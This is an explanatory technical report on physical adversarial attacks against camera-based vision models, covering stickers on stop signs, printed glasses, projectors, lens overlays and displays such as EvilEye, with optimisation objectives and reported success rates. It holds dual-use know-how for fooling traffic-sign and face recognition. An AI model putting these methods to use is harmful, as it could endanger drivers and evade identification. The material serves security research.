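# Physical adversarial examples against cameras: perturbations on the object or at the sensor, fixed or changing

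## How a camera image is formed and how a perturbation survives it

A physical adversarial example is a deliberate change to a scene or camera that causes a computer vision model to make a mistake, without any change to the model's software. This change, called the perturbation, can be a sticker on a stop sign, light from a projector or a transparent film in front of a lens. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on models that read traffic signs, recognise faces and detect people in surveillance video. The attacks differ in whether the perturbation is on the object or at the camera, and in whether it can change while the camera runs. In every case, the perturbation reaches the model only as part of a recorded image, and the recording process alters it.

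### From the sign to the decision

Daylight falls on a stop sign ahead of a car with a front camera, and the paint reflects part of it. The reflected light is roughly the incoming light multiplied by the fraction the paint reflects, colour by colour, so the same red turns dark at dusk and takes on a tint under a street lamp. A pattern on the sign keeps its layout as the lighting changes, but not its colour values. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on vehicle cameras, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) count sunbeams, shadows and weather among the influences that carry through to every later stage.

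The lens projects the sign onto the image sensor with a little blur, at a size that depends on distance. Fine detail is lost as the sign gets farther away. For example, if a checkerboard pattern has a hundred cells across the sign, each cell is three pixels wide when the sign spans 300 pixels. At ten times the distance, the sign spans 30 pixels, each pixel averages about eleven cells, and the checkerboard appears plain grey.

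The sensor is an array of light-sensitive elements that collect photons for the length of the exposure. If the car moves during that time, edges smear. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a paper on rendering scenes from raw photographs, explains that the number of photons also fluctuates at random (shot noise) and that the circuitry that reads the elements adds more noise. The typical fluctuation in a count of N photons is the square root of N, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. A pattern that shifts brightness by 2% stands out from the noise at 10,000 photons per pixel, but at 100 it can't be seen in any single pixel.

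The sensor's elements cannot separate colours, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over them. In the common Bayer mosaic, each block of four pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters, so the sensor measures red at only one pixel in four. Many sensors then read the rows one after another, a design called a rolling shutter, which attackers can exploit with flickering light. A converter turns each reading into a number, typically of 10 to 14 bits.

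The camera's image signal processor then turns raw sensor readings into a finished image. Its stages vary by manufacturer, but *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives a typical order for most of those described below. Each stage affects a fine pattern differently.

| Stage | What it does | Effect on a fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours | Blurs pixel-sized colour detail, sometimes adds false colour |
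| Denoising | Smooths small random variation | Removes a faint pattern along with the noise |
| White balance, colour correction | Rescale and mix the colour channels | Shift the colours, keep the layout |
| Tone mapping | Squeezes a wide brightness range into a narrow one | Flattens contrast in bright areas |
| Scaling, compression | Shrink the image and discard detail | Average neighbouring pixels, drop the finest texture |

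Some stages of the camera pipeline matter little to a vision model's ordinary work. In *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017) ran eight vision algorithms on simulated camera output, switching stages on and off. For all but one algorithm, only demosaicing and gamma compression (a simple kind of tone mapping) had a significant effect on accuracy. However, they retrained the neural networks for each version of the pipeline, so the networks could adapt to it.

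Changing the camera affects adversarial patterns much more than it affects clean images. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) put the same classifier behind different image signal processors and looked for perturbations that would fool it with one camera but not with the others. These perturbations fooled the classifier 92% of the time on the targeted camera. A classifier can therefore be about equally accurate on clean stop signs from two cameras and still label a tampered sign differently depending on which camera took the image.

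The finished image goes to the model. In many systems, software also uses it to set exposure and gain for later frames, as Kühr and colleagues describe, so a bright patch in one corner can change how the camera records everything else. The model may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, or a detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each a label and a confidence score. A car needs a detector, and an attacker can try to make the detector miss a real sign (a hiding attack) or detect a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack).

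### Adversarial examples in pixels and in the world

The idea began with changes to pixel values. Suppose a model f labels an image x correctly. An adversarial example is a second image, x + δ, that f labels wrongly even though δ changes no pixel value by more than a small limit ε. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, ε might be 4 or 8. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They suggested that the images are so improbable that ordinary testing hardly ever finds one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to virtually every test image.

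The effect of δ depends on its direction as well as its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial perturbations as small but worst-case changes, and attributes models' vulnerability to them to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, and small changes to each add up if they all push the model towards error. Random changes mostly cancel. This fits the finding in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation.

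In the physical version, the model receives c(x + δ) instead of x + δ, where c stands for everything between the attacker's design and the model's input: printing, light, lens, sensor and processor. The attacker needs f(c(x + δ)) to be wrong. An attacker who tampers with the camera changes c instead of adding δ. Physical attackers also usually drop the limit ε. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, note that attackers often make physical perturbations plainly visible to ensure that the camera captures them. A sticker may cover only part of a sign, but it can use any colour a printer can produce.

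### What printing and photographing destroy

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether pixel-sized changes would survive being photographed. They printed clean and perturbed photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, cropped the results automatically and gave the crops to Inception v3, an image classifier. They compared three ways of making the perturbation. The "fast" method takes a single step and moves every pixel value by the full ε. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and ends with a finer pattern. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label the model rates least probable for the image.

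They measured the destruction rate. Among images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly once perturbed, this is the share that it labels correctly again in the photograph. On randomly chosen images (102 for each setting), printing and photographing destroyed 12.5% of the adversarial examples made by the fast method at ε = 16 and 90.3% of those made by the least-likely-class method at ε = 4.

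At ε = 16, the subtler least-likely-class method cut the model's accuracy on the digital files to 1.0%, against 36.3% for the fast method. But in the photographs, accuracy was 60.0% with the least-likely-class method and 36.4% with the fast method. Preselecting images that already fooled the model with high confidence did not always help. When Kurakin and colleagues did so, the destruction rate of the basic iterative method at ε = 16 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. They attribute this to iterative methods reaching such confidence through delicate adjustments between exact pixel values, which a half-pixel shift or a slightly wrong ink is enough to upset.

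To find out which part of the process destroys adversarial examples, they applied simple digital changes to 1,000 images. Brightness and contrast shifts destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of those from iterative methods. The stages of the camera would predict this difference, since blur alters the layout of a pattern while a brightness shift preserves it.

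The camera pointed almost straight at the page, which made the experiment an easier test, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that nobody had tried these prints under larger changes of angle, distance or lighting. But Kurakin and colleagues did not try to account for the camera when they designed the perturbation, which made the test harder, so they called their success rates a lower bound.

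Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the test with a newer classifier, this time allowing for the camera. They printed and photographed each successive version of the perturbation, and the optimiser judged it by the model's response to the photograph. With an ordinary iterative perturbation at ε = 4, the model classified none of six images correctly on screen and three of six on paper. With the perturbation optimised through the camera, it classified three correctly on screen and none on paper. With only six images, each one changes the rate by 17 percentage points, though the result was the same at ε = 8 and ε = 16. Printing still weakens attacks that ignore the camera, and *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on robot-control models, reports that a patch optimised only in digital form generally fails once printed.

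### A pattern for many views

A flat page in front of a phone is one view. An approaching car goes through a long series of them, and a pattern tuned to the first may be useless by the tenth. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced: optimise the perturbation for its average effect over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. In their formulation the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

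E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T.

Here x is the original picture or surface texture and x′ is the altered one. T is a collection of transformations with a probability for each: turning the object, moving it away, dimming the light, adding camera noise. A single draw from T is written t, and t(x′) is the altered object as the model would receive it in that view. The label y is the wrong one the attacker wants, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model gives it. E means the average over draws of t. The second term penalizes visible changes, where d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

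Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Each entry is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Pattern A works well head-on, while pattern B works moderately well from every view.

| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Near, head-on | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Near, from the side | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Far away | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average of log P | −1.77 | −0.43 |

An attacker who tried only the first view would choose A, but B has the higher average over three equally likely views. Because a label with a probability above one half always wins, B fools the model in all three views, while A does so reliably in only one. Now suppose B is more conspicuous, with an average visible difference of 4 compared with 2 for A. With λ = 0.1, B still wins with a total of −0.83 against −1.97 for A, but A comes out ahead once λ rises above about 0.67. Athalye and colleagues found the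 same trade-off between robustness and visibility in practice, where a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reported strong results for its time. In simulation, the classifier gave flat images the attacker's label in 96.4% of cases on average, with each image tested under 1,000 random transformations. The figure for simulated three-dimensional objects was 83.4%. The researchers also made a turtle and a baseball with a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

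The technique's weakness is T, the attacker's guess at the distribution of views. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that they could only approximate the true distribution. The technique is still in common use, according to *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to evaluate patches. Once the patch is on a wall or sign, it is fixed, and its effect depends on the path the camera takes past it.

### One pattern for every image, and what the attacker knows

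Expectation over transformation averages over views of one object, whereas a universal perturbation is a single perturbation meant to work on many different images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that very small ones exist. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the formal definition as two conditions. The size of the perturbation v must stay below a set limit, and for an image x drawn at random from the data, the model must label x + v differently from x with at least a chosen probability. Universality matters most at the camera, because a mark on a lens lies over every image the camera takes, whatever the scene, and the attacker cannot tailor it to each one.

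How easily an attacker can find such a pattern depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and weights, and can calculate which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither, and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the structure but not the weights. Attackers who lack this knowledge often use a transfer attack, designing the perturbation on a model they have and using it on one they cannot inspect. Kurakin and colleagues did this on a small scale when prints made for Inception v3 also fooled a phone app that used a different model.

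Attacks have transferred much less reliably to commercial products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published hiding attacks on four car models sold in the United States. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between academic models. However, an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars.

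The camera is a second unknown, and "white-box" in a paper's title or abstract seldom means that the attacker knows how the camera works. Manufacturers keep their image signal processors proprietary, so Phan and colleagues had to train a neural network to imitate each processor before they could optimise an attack against it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected whether a patch kept working.

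### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the model errs as the attacker intended. The rate can depend heavily on what the attacker intended. The classifier labeled the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and gave it some other wrong label in another 31, so the success rate was 59% if the attacker needed the espresso label and 90% if any mistake was enough.

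Small sample sizes are a common problem. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed patterns under a camera that looks almost straight down, found a rate of 0.121 in simulation and an upper bound of 0.133 from physical trials. The two figures are compatible, but only because the physical sample was too small to reveal any gap between them. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames, which many studies report, do not permit a fair comparison between patches.

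An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is counted per decision or per encounter. Suppose a car's detector makes five decisions about a sign as the car approaches it, and an attack succeeds in each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. A hiding attack that has to succeed all five times does so in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of encounters. An appearing attack that needs to succeed only once does so in 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones look alike, so successes and failures come in runs. If all five decisions always had the same outcome, both rates would be 80%.

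Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of an attack that fails throughout one half of the approach and succeeds throughout the other. Its success rate per frame is 50%. If the car remembers a detected sign until it has passed it, as three of the four tested cars did, the success rate per encounter is 0% for hiding a sign and 100% for making one appear. They also tested RP2, a well-known sticker attack on stop signs, outdoors with real prints and white-box knowledge. It hid the sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres and in 10.0% at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%, but they estimated a success rate of only 6.6% for a whole encounter.

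Expectation over transformation does not solve this problem, because its objective is an average over views. The logarithm in the objective helps somewhat, since it penalises a view in which the attack almost certainly fails far more than it rewards a small gain elsewhere. A pattern can still score well even if the detector recognises the sign at one distance, and that may be enough for a hiding attack to fail.

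## The two distinctions: where the perturbation sits and when it can change

Physical attacks on cameras differ in where the perturbation sits and whether the attacker can change it once it is in place. A sticker on a stop sign can affect every camera that passes, but only at that sign, while a sticker on a lens affects one camera but overlays every sign in its view. The attacker can't change the pattern on either sticker, but can switch patterns with a projector or a display. Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, classify physical attacks by these two properties to place their own attack, EvilEye, which shows patterns on a small transparent display in front of a camera's lens.

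### The classification and its terms

Han and colleagues separate attacks that modify an object from attacks that modify the sensor. They also call an attack static if the attacker calculates it ahead of time and dynamic if it can change at run time. An online attack is a dynamic attack that generates its perturbation from the current context. They label EvilEye and seven earlier attacks roughly as follows.

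| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Three attacks with patches or stickers on objects | Two attacks with projected patterns |
| Sensor | Two attacks with transparent stickers on the lens | EvilEye, also online |

Their table separately marks attacks that "could plausibly" take an approach, so it classifies attacks partly by what the equipment allows. This is sensible, since a projector that shows one pattern throughout an experiment is still dynamic because the attacker could have changed the pattern.

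A perturbation is object-level if the attacker places it on, or shines it onto, something in the scene. It is sensor-level if it acts at the camera's cover, lens, image sensor, stabiliser or signal path. Turning the camera towards something else distinguishes the two, because only a sensor-level perturbation stays in the image.

An attack is static if the attacker both computes the perturbation beforehand and cannot change it once it is in place. These conditions usually occur together, but EvilEye meets only the first, because its patterns are ready in advance but easy to swap. An attack is dynamic if the attacker can switch or alter the perturbation while the camera is running, so coming back at night to replace a sticker doesn't count. A dynamic attack is also online if the choice of perturbation depends on what the camera is facing at that moment. A projector that changes patterns on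 a timer is dynamic but not online.

### Where each attack enters the image

One equation for the light at a single pixel shows what each kind of attack can alter:

I = g( T · [ m · R · (L + P) + V ] )

L is the ordinary light that falls on the part of the scene behind that pixel, and R is the fraction that the surface reflects. P is extra light that an attacker shines on the same spot. An overlay in front of the lens lets through a fraction m of the scene's light and adds light V of its own, by scattering or glowing. T is the exposure time, and g stands for everything that happens after light reaches the sensor. With no attack, P and V are 0 and m is 1, so I = g(T · R · L). The equation applies to each colour separately and ignores blur and glossy reflections.

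A sticker on a sign changes R. A projector adds P before the reflection, so R multiplies the attacker's light too. A beam that stands out on white paint may therefore hardly show on black. A lens overlay changes m and V and blends with the scene behind it. The overlay is far too close to the camera to be in focus, so m and V change only gradually across the image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that its lens stickers could produce only blurry dots, without the fine detail of most adversarial patterns.

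Attacks on the camera's operation change T or g. With automatic exposure, a bright light aimed into the lens raises V and can shorten T for the whole next frame. With a rolling shutter, P and V can differ from row to row. If the exposure is short and a lamp is on while the sensor exposes the first hundred rows, then off for the next hundred, the lamp brightens only the first hundred and the image shows a stripe. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) used this effect to put multicoloured stripes across the image of an object lit by a rapidly changing lamp.

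The equation also explains why daylight weakens some attacks much more than others. In the invented example below, a dark part of a sign reflects 20% of the light and the white part next to it reflects 80%. Each attack raises the dark part's brightness from 20 to 50 in dim light. The example gives this brightness as a percentage of the white part's, which matters more than the raw value because the camera shortens its exposure in bright light.

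| Attack on the dark part | Dim light, L = 100 | Bright light, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (25%) | 200 (25%) |
| Sticker on the sign, R = 0.5 | 50 (63%) | 500 (63%) |
| Sticker on the lens, m = 0.5, V = 0.4 · L | 50 (63%) | 500 (63%) |
| Projector, P = 150 | 50 (63%) | 230 (29%) |
| Display at the lens, m = 1, V = 30 | 50 (63%) | 230 (29%) |

The stickers only reflect or scatter daylight, so they get brighter along with the scene. The projector and the display have a fixed output, so in bright light they barely shift the dark part from its normal 25%. The loss in daylight therefore correlates more closely with whether an attack is static or dynamic than with whether it is on the object or at the sensor. An overlay that could change how much light it blocked without emitting any would be an exception, because it would be dynamic but would alter m, not V.

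Location still matters, though. In the example, the projector must put 150 units of light on the sign to match the display's 30, because the dark paint absorbs four-fifths of the beam. Han and colleagues also attribute EvilEye's resistance to ambient light to the display being close to the camera.

They write every attack more simply, as F(x + I_p), where x is the recorded frame, I_p is the perturbation and F is the recognition model. Any attack fits this form if I_p means the difference between the picture with the attack and the picture without it, but then I_p is not a fixed pattern. In the example, the sticker on the sign adds 30 in dim light and 300 in bright light. The projector adds 30 on dark paint and would add 120 on white paint.

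A display that blocks nothing is closest to a true addition, since it adds the same V whatever is behind it, at least until the exposure changes or the sensor saturates. Han and colleagues relied on this to learn how a pattern on the display would look to the camera. They photographed an empty scene with the display on and off, keeping exposure and white balance fixed, and subtracted one picture from the other. The method suits EvilEye but would give the wrong answer for a projector, because the effect of projected light depends on the surface it hits.

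### Other ways to divide the attacks

Surveys of the field classify attacks differently from this report. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, by Wei, Tang and colleagues, distinguishes three locations: the object, the camera and the space between them. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, by Wei, Pu and colleagues, separates attacks that manipulate real objects from those that interfere with the camera's imaging process, then sorts them by physical form. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), also sorts attacks by form, and separates "invasion" attacks, which modify the target object itself, from "non-invasion" attacks, which do not require the attacker to modify it by hand.

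The schemes agree on stickers on signs and on little else. The last column of this table applies the definitions given above.

| Attack | Wei, Tang and colleagues | Wei, Pu and colleagues | Wang, Yao and colleagues | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Object | Patch | Patch, invasion | Object |
| Pattern projected onto a sign | Space between | Adversarial light | Optical, non-invasion | Object |
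| Flickering light on an object | Camera | Adversarial light | Optical, non-invasion | Object |
| Sticker on a lens | Sticker | Disturbed camera imaging | Patch | Sensor |

The most instructive disagreement is over the flickering light. The lamp shines on an object and the attacker never touches the camera, but the stripes appear only because of the rolling shutter. Wei, Tang and colleagues classify the attack by the component it exploits, while Wei, Pu and colleagues classify it by what the attacker uses. Both are reasonable. Knowing the component helps a defender, because a sensor that exposed all its rows at once would record an even tint instead of stripes. Knowing where the perturbation sits shows what the attacker needs access to, which here is only the lighting.

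The perturbations that Phan and colleagues tuned to particular image signal processors raise the same problem. Both surveys list them under the camera, but Wang, Yao and colleagues report that they still worked when printed and photographed again, with nothing attached to the camera. Such a print is object-level, even though its effect depends on which camera photographs it.

A category for the space between object and camera would group quite different attacks. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes its sticker as lying on the optical path between camera and object, which also describes a projector's beam. But the beam changes how one object appears to every camera that views it, while the sticker changes how every object appears to one camera. In the equation, the surface's reflectance multiplies the projector's P but not the sticker's V.

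Lens attacks fit less well into the scheme of Wang, Yao and colleagues, who define physical attacks as changes to the region of the image that contains the object. They reason that nobody can modify the background, such as the sky, but a mark on the lens can cover the sky. Their own table includes a translucent lens patch, which they group with ordinary patches. Their division into invasive and non-invasive attacks doesn't help either. A lens sticker would seem to count as non-invasive because it leaves the target object alone, although the attacker must have had physical access to the camera.

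Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify attacks partly by their consequences. They define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the environment so that the vehicle itself fails, for example by crashing. A wrong label from one model is not enough. They kept 21 papers from 9,748 search results. "System-level" is unrelated to "sensor-level", though the two are easily confused, and an attacker who tampers with the vehicle's own camera may not be manipulating its environment in their sense. Where a perturbation sits and when it can change also don't determine whether the vehicle fails, because a misread sign may or may not lead to a crash however the attacker caused it.

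An attack can also use both locations, as in *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), where a lens filter takes effect when a certain patch is in the scene.

### "Dynamic" attacks and moving cameras

The word "dynamic" causes confusion in this literature because it can describe either the test or the attack. The survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues uses it for the test. A physical test is stationary if the camera and the adversarial object both stay still, and dynamic if either moves. Flying a camera drone over a parked car with a printed pattern on its roof is therefore a dynamic test of a static attack, since the camera moves but the pattern is fixed. A projector aimed at a sign in front of a camera on a tripod is a dynamic attack in a stationary test, since the projected pattern can change while the camera and sign stay still.

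This second combination is common. Of the 38 attacks on image recognition in their table, 36 are labelled "Static" for the type of physical test, including all nine optical ones. The label describes how an attack was tested, so it can apply even to an attack that uses a projector, which can be switched off. It does show that most of this research barely addressed movement, even where the equipment could have adapted to it.

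Papers also use "dynamic" in other senses. The survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues includes a "dynamic adversarial patch", a pattern on clothing designed to allow for creases. The cloth moves, but the attacker cannot change the pattern, so the attack is static. *Embodied Laser Attack*, discussed below, uses "dynamic" for scenarios in which the target and its surroundings keep changing.

The lamp in *Invisible Perturbations* is dynamic because the attacker can switch it off or give it another cycle. Its flicker, which is too fast for people to see, does not make it dynamic, since the lamp could repeat the same cycle all day. Wei, Pu and colleagues describe a related case in action recognition, where the model takes a series of frames as input and the attacker tints each whole frame with a controlled LED. The change over time is itself the perturbation in this case, and an attacker could in principle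 work out the entire sequence beforehand.

### Choosing a stored pattern and computing a new one

Han and colleagues define an online attack as one that "generates" its perturbation from the current context. EvilEye doesn't quite fit this definition, because its designers compute a pattern for each type of sign in advance and store the patterns in a database. While the camera runs, a second source of information indicates which sign is coming up, and the display shows the stored pattern for that sign. The designers say in a footnote that off-the-shelf embedded hardware may be too slow to generate patterns in real time. EvilEye is still online in the sense used here, because it chooses its pattern based on what the camera is facing.

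The advantage of choosing follows from a short piece of mathematics. Let J(y, θ) be the attacker's average loss, a measure of how badly pattern θ does on images of sign type y, and let p(y) be the share of signs of that type. Then

min over θ of Σ p(y) · J(y, θ) ≥ Σ p(y) · [ min over θ of J(y, θ) ]

The left side is the lowest loss that a static attacker can reach with one pattern for all signs, and the right side is the lowest loss with a separate pattern for each type of sign. Separate patterns can never do worse, since the attacker could use the same pattern for every type, and they do better unless one pattern is best for every type. By the same reasoning, a pattern computed for each individual image would do at least as well as a stored pattern for its type.

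All this assumes that the attacker picks the right pattern in time. Hypothetical success rates show how much error the method tolerates.

| Pattern | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs | Average, if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for stop signs | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Made for speed-limit signs | 25% | 90% | 57.5% |
| Compromise for both | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |

An attacker limited to one pattern would use the compromise and succeed 67.5% of the time. An attacker who could choose between patterns would succeed 92.5% of the time (the average of 95% and 90%) if every choice were right, and 27.5% if every choice were wrong. Choosing therefore beats the compromise as long as fewer than about 38% of the choices are wrong, which isn't hard to achieve if the attacker knows the route and the signs don't move.

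Computing a new pattern in time is harder. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second, so a pattern that takes that long to compute is designed for a view the camera no longer has. Han and colleagues therefore optimise each stored pattern over many views, as the designer of a printed patch would, so that it works across a range of conditions instead of being perfect for one frame.

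EvilEye changes its pattern to suit the type of sign, but not the camera's view of it. As the camera approaches a stop sign, EvilEye shows one pattern throughout, which can fail at a particular distance just as a sticker can. An attacker could store separate patterns for near and far, but would then also need to know the distance.

*Embodied Laser Attack* (2023) proposes actively adapting the attack to the current scene instead of using expectation over transformation, which it describes as static and offline. According to the paper, attackers can rarely get the victim camera's own picture, so they have to infer it from another sensor's view, quickly enough to keep up with a changing scene. Inferring the picture is easier at the lens, where a second camera can point in nearly the same direction as the victim camera.

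### Whether EvilEye was the first of its kind

Han and colleagues conclude that EvilEye is the first "sensor-first, dynamic" framework for physical attacks on machine learning. Their table supports this, since it lists no earlier attack that is both dynamic and at the sensor, but it omits several attacks that they describe in their related work section.

GhostImage, by Man and colleagues, is the clearest counterexample. As Han and colleagues describe it, the attack uses a projector to inject arbitrary patterns, such as a stop sign, into the camera's image by exploiting ghosting in the optics and automatic exposure control. By Han and colleagues' definitions, the attack is sensor-level because the perturbation arises inside the camera, and dynamic because the projector can change the pattern. Their introduction does not settle how to classify it, because it cites GhostImage both among static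 attacks on objects and among attacks that modify sensors.

Their objections to GhostImage are that it is sensitive to ambient light and hard to use against a moving camera. A display that travels with the camera does better on both counts, but how well an attack works does not determine which class it belongs to.

Two other omissions count against the claim. Ji and colleagues disturbed a camera's motion sensors with sound, so that the stabiliser blurred the image and the model misclassified it. The attacker controls the sound while the camera runs, and its effect is at the sensor. Köhler and colleagues exploited the rolling shutter with a bright, modulated light. Han and colleagues describe the result only as image disruption, so it could be called interference rather than a pattern optimised against a model. That objection is harder to make to the attack by Ji and colleagues, who deliberately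 designed their signals and caused misclassification.

*Invisible Perturbations*, published two years before EvilEye, used a flickering lamp in an attack that is certainly dynamic, but classification schemes differ on whether it is an attack at the camera. Wei, Tang and colleagues classify attacks by the component they exploit, which makes it an earlier example of a dynamic attack at the camera. Under a scheme based on where the perturbation sits, it is an attack on an object and does not contradict the claim that EvilEye was first.

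EvilEye may well have been the first online sensor-level attack, and the first to use a transparent display at the lens. Han and colleagues do not mention choosing the perturbation according to the object in view when they describe the earlier sensor attacks.

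## Fixed patterns on objects

An attacker can't correct a printed pattern once it is on a sign, a car or a pair of glasses, so they have to design it to work despite distortion by the printer and camera, and from every position where the camera might see the object.

### Designing a pattern for print

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed that perturbations designed only for digital images are poorly suited to physical objects. They altered photographs so that face-recognition models took each person for someone else. When they could change the whole face, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation shifted its pixels by 22.9 levels on average, more than 13 times as much.

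They moved the perturbation to the front of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, and allowed large colour changes there. They also added two penalties to the optimisation. The first is a non-printability score. If p₁ to pₙ are the colours that the printer can make, a colour c in the design scores

N(c) = |c − p₁| · |c − p₂| · … · |c − pₙ|

Suppose a printer can make only three greys, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The score for a shade is the product of its differences from these three greys. A shade of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0 because it exactly matches one of them. Pure white scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, so minimising the score favours greys the printer can produce.

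The second penalty sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches over speckled ones. Cameras seldom record extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so a speckled patch would lose much of its effect.

Three of the researchers then wore printed glasses in front of a camera indoors, at a fixed distance. The models failed to recognise them in 80% to 100% of photographs, depending on the wearer and the model. Impersonating a specific person was much less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100%. One wearer passed for an actress in 88% of photographs, but in only 48% when the system rejected low-confidence matches.

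Road signs are harder, because the camera's distance and angle keep changing and the attacker can't control the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the RP2 algorithm for this case. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + N(δ) + E[ J( f(x + t(M · δ)), y* ) ]

The mask M is a grid with a one wherever the attacker may put a sticker and a zero everywhere else. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises the size of the perturbation inside the mask, and the second is the non-printability score of the perturbation's colours. In the third term, x is a picture of the sign in one view, and t turns and scales the sticker to match the sign in that picture. J measures how far the output of the model f is from the attacker's label y*, and E averages J over many pictures.

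Eykholt and colleagues adapted expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues had only simulated their views, but a simulation can miss physical effects, so Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels. They also used the mask as a disguise by shaping it like graffiti, which people see on signs often enough to ignore.

### RP2 on a real stop sign

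Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers, one trained on American signs and one on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones. They wanted the first to classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 and the second to classify it as a speed limit of 80. In the lab, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. They also filmed it from a car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame.

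| Pattern | Classifier | Lab positions with the attacker's label | Drive-by frames with the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | American | 10 of 15 | No result given |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, the American classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a probability of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for Stop. The graffiti-like stickers failed five times, always from about three metres away or closer. Wang and colleagues later tested RP2 outdoors over much longer distances and also found the attack weaker at close range.

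The test conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers cropped each image by hand to match the pictures used to design the attack. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the attacker's label in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They still caused some error in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A detector also has to find the sign in the image, whereas a classifier given a cropped sign does not. *Adversarial camera stickers* cites experiments from 2017 in which the RP2 signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues report that they later extended the method to a detector. The drive-by results are historically important as evidence that a fixed pattern can keep fooling a classifier as the view changes, but they are poor evidence of what a complete driving system would do.

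### How many pixels the pattern gets

The width of an object in the image follows from similar triangles:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width of the object ÷ distance

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a sign 0.75 metres wide, this gives the values below. The last column is the width of the narrowest pair of dark and light stripes the camera can separate, since each pair must span at least two pixels.

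| Distance | Width of the sign | Width of a 10 cm sticker | Narrowest visible stripe pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 15 pixels | 2 pixels | 10 cm |
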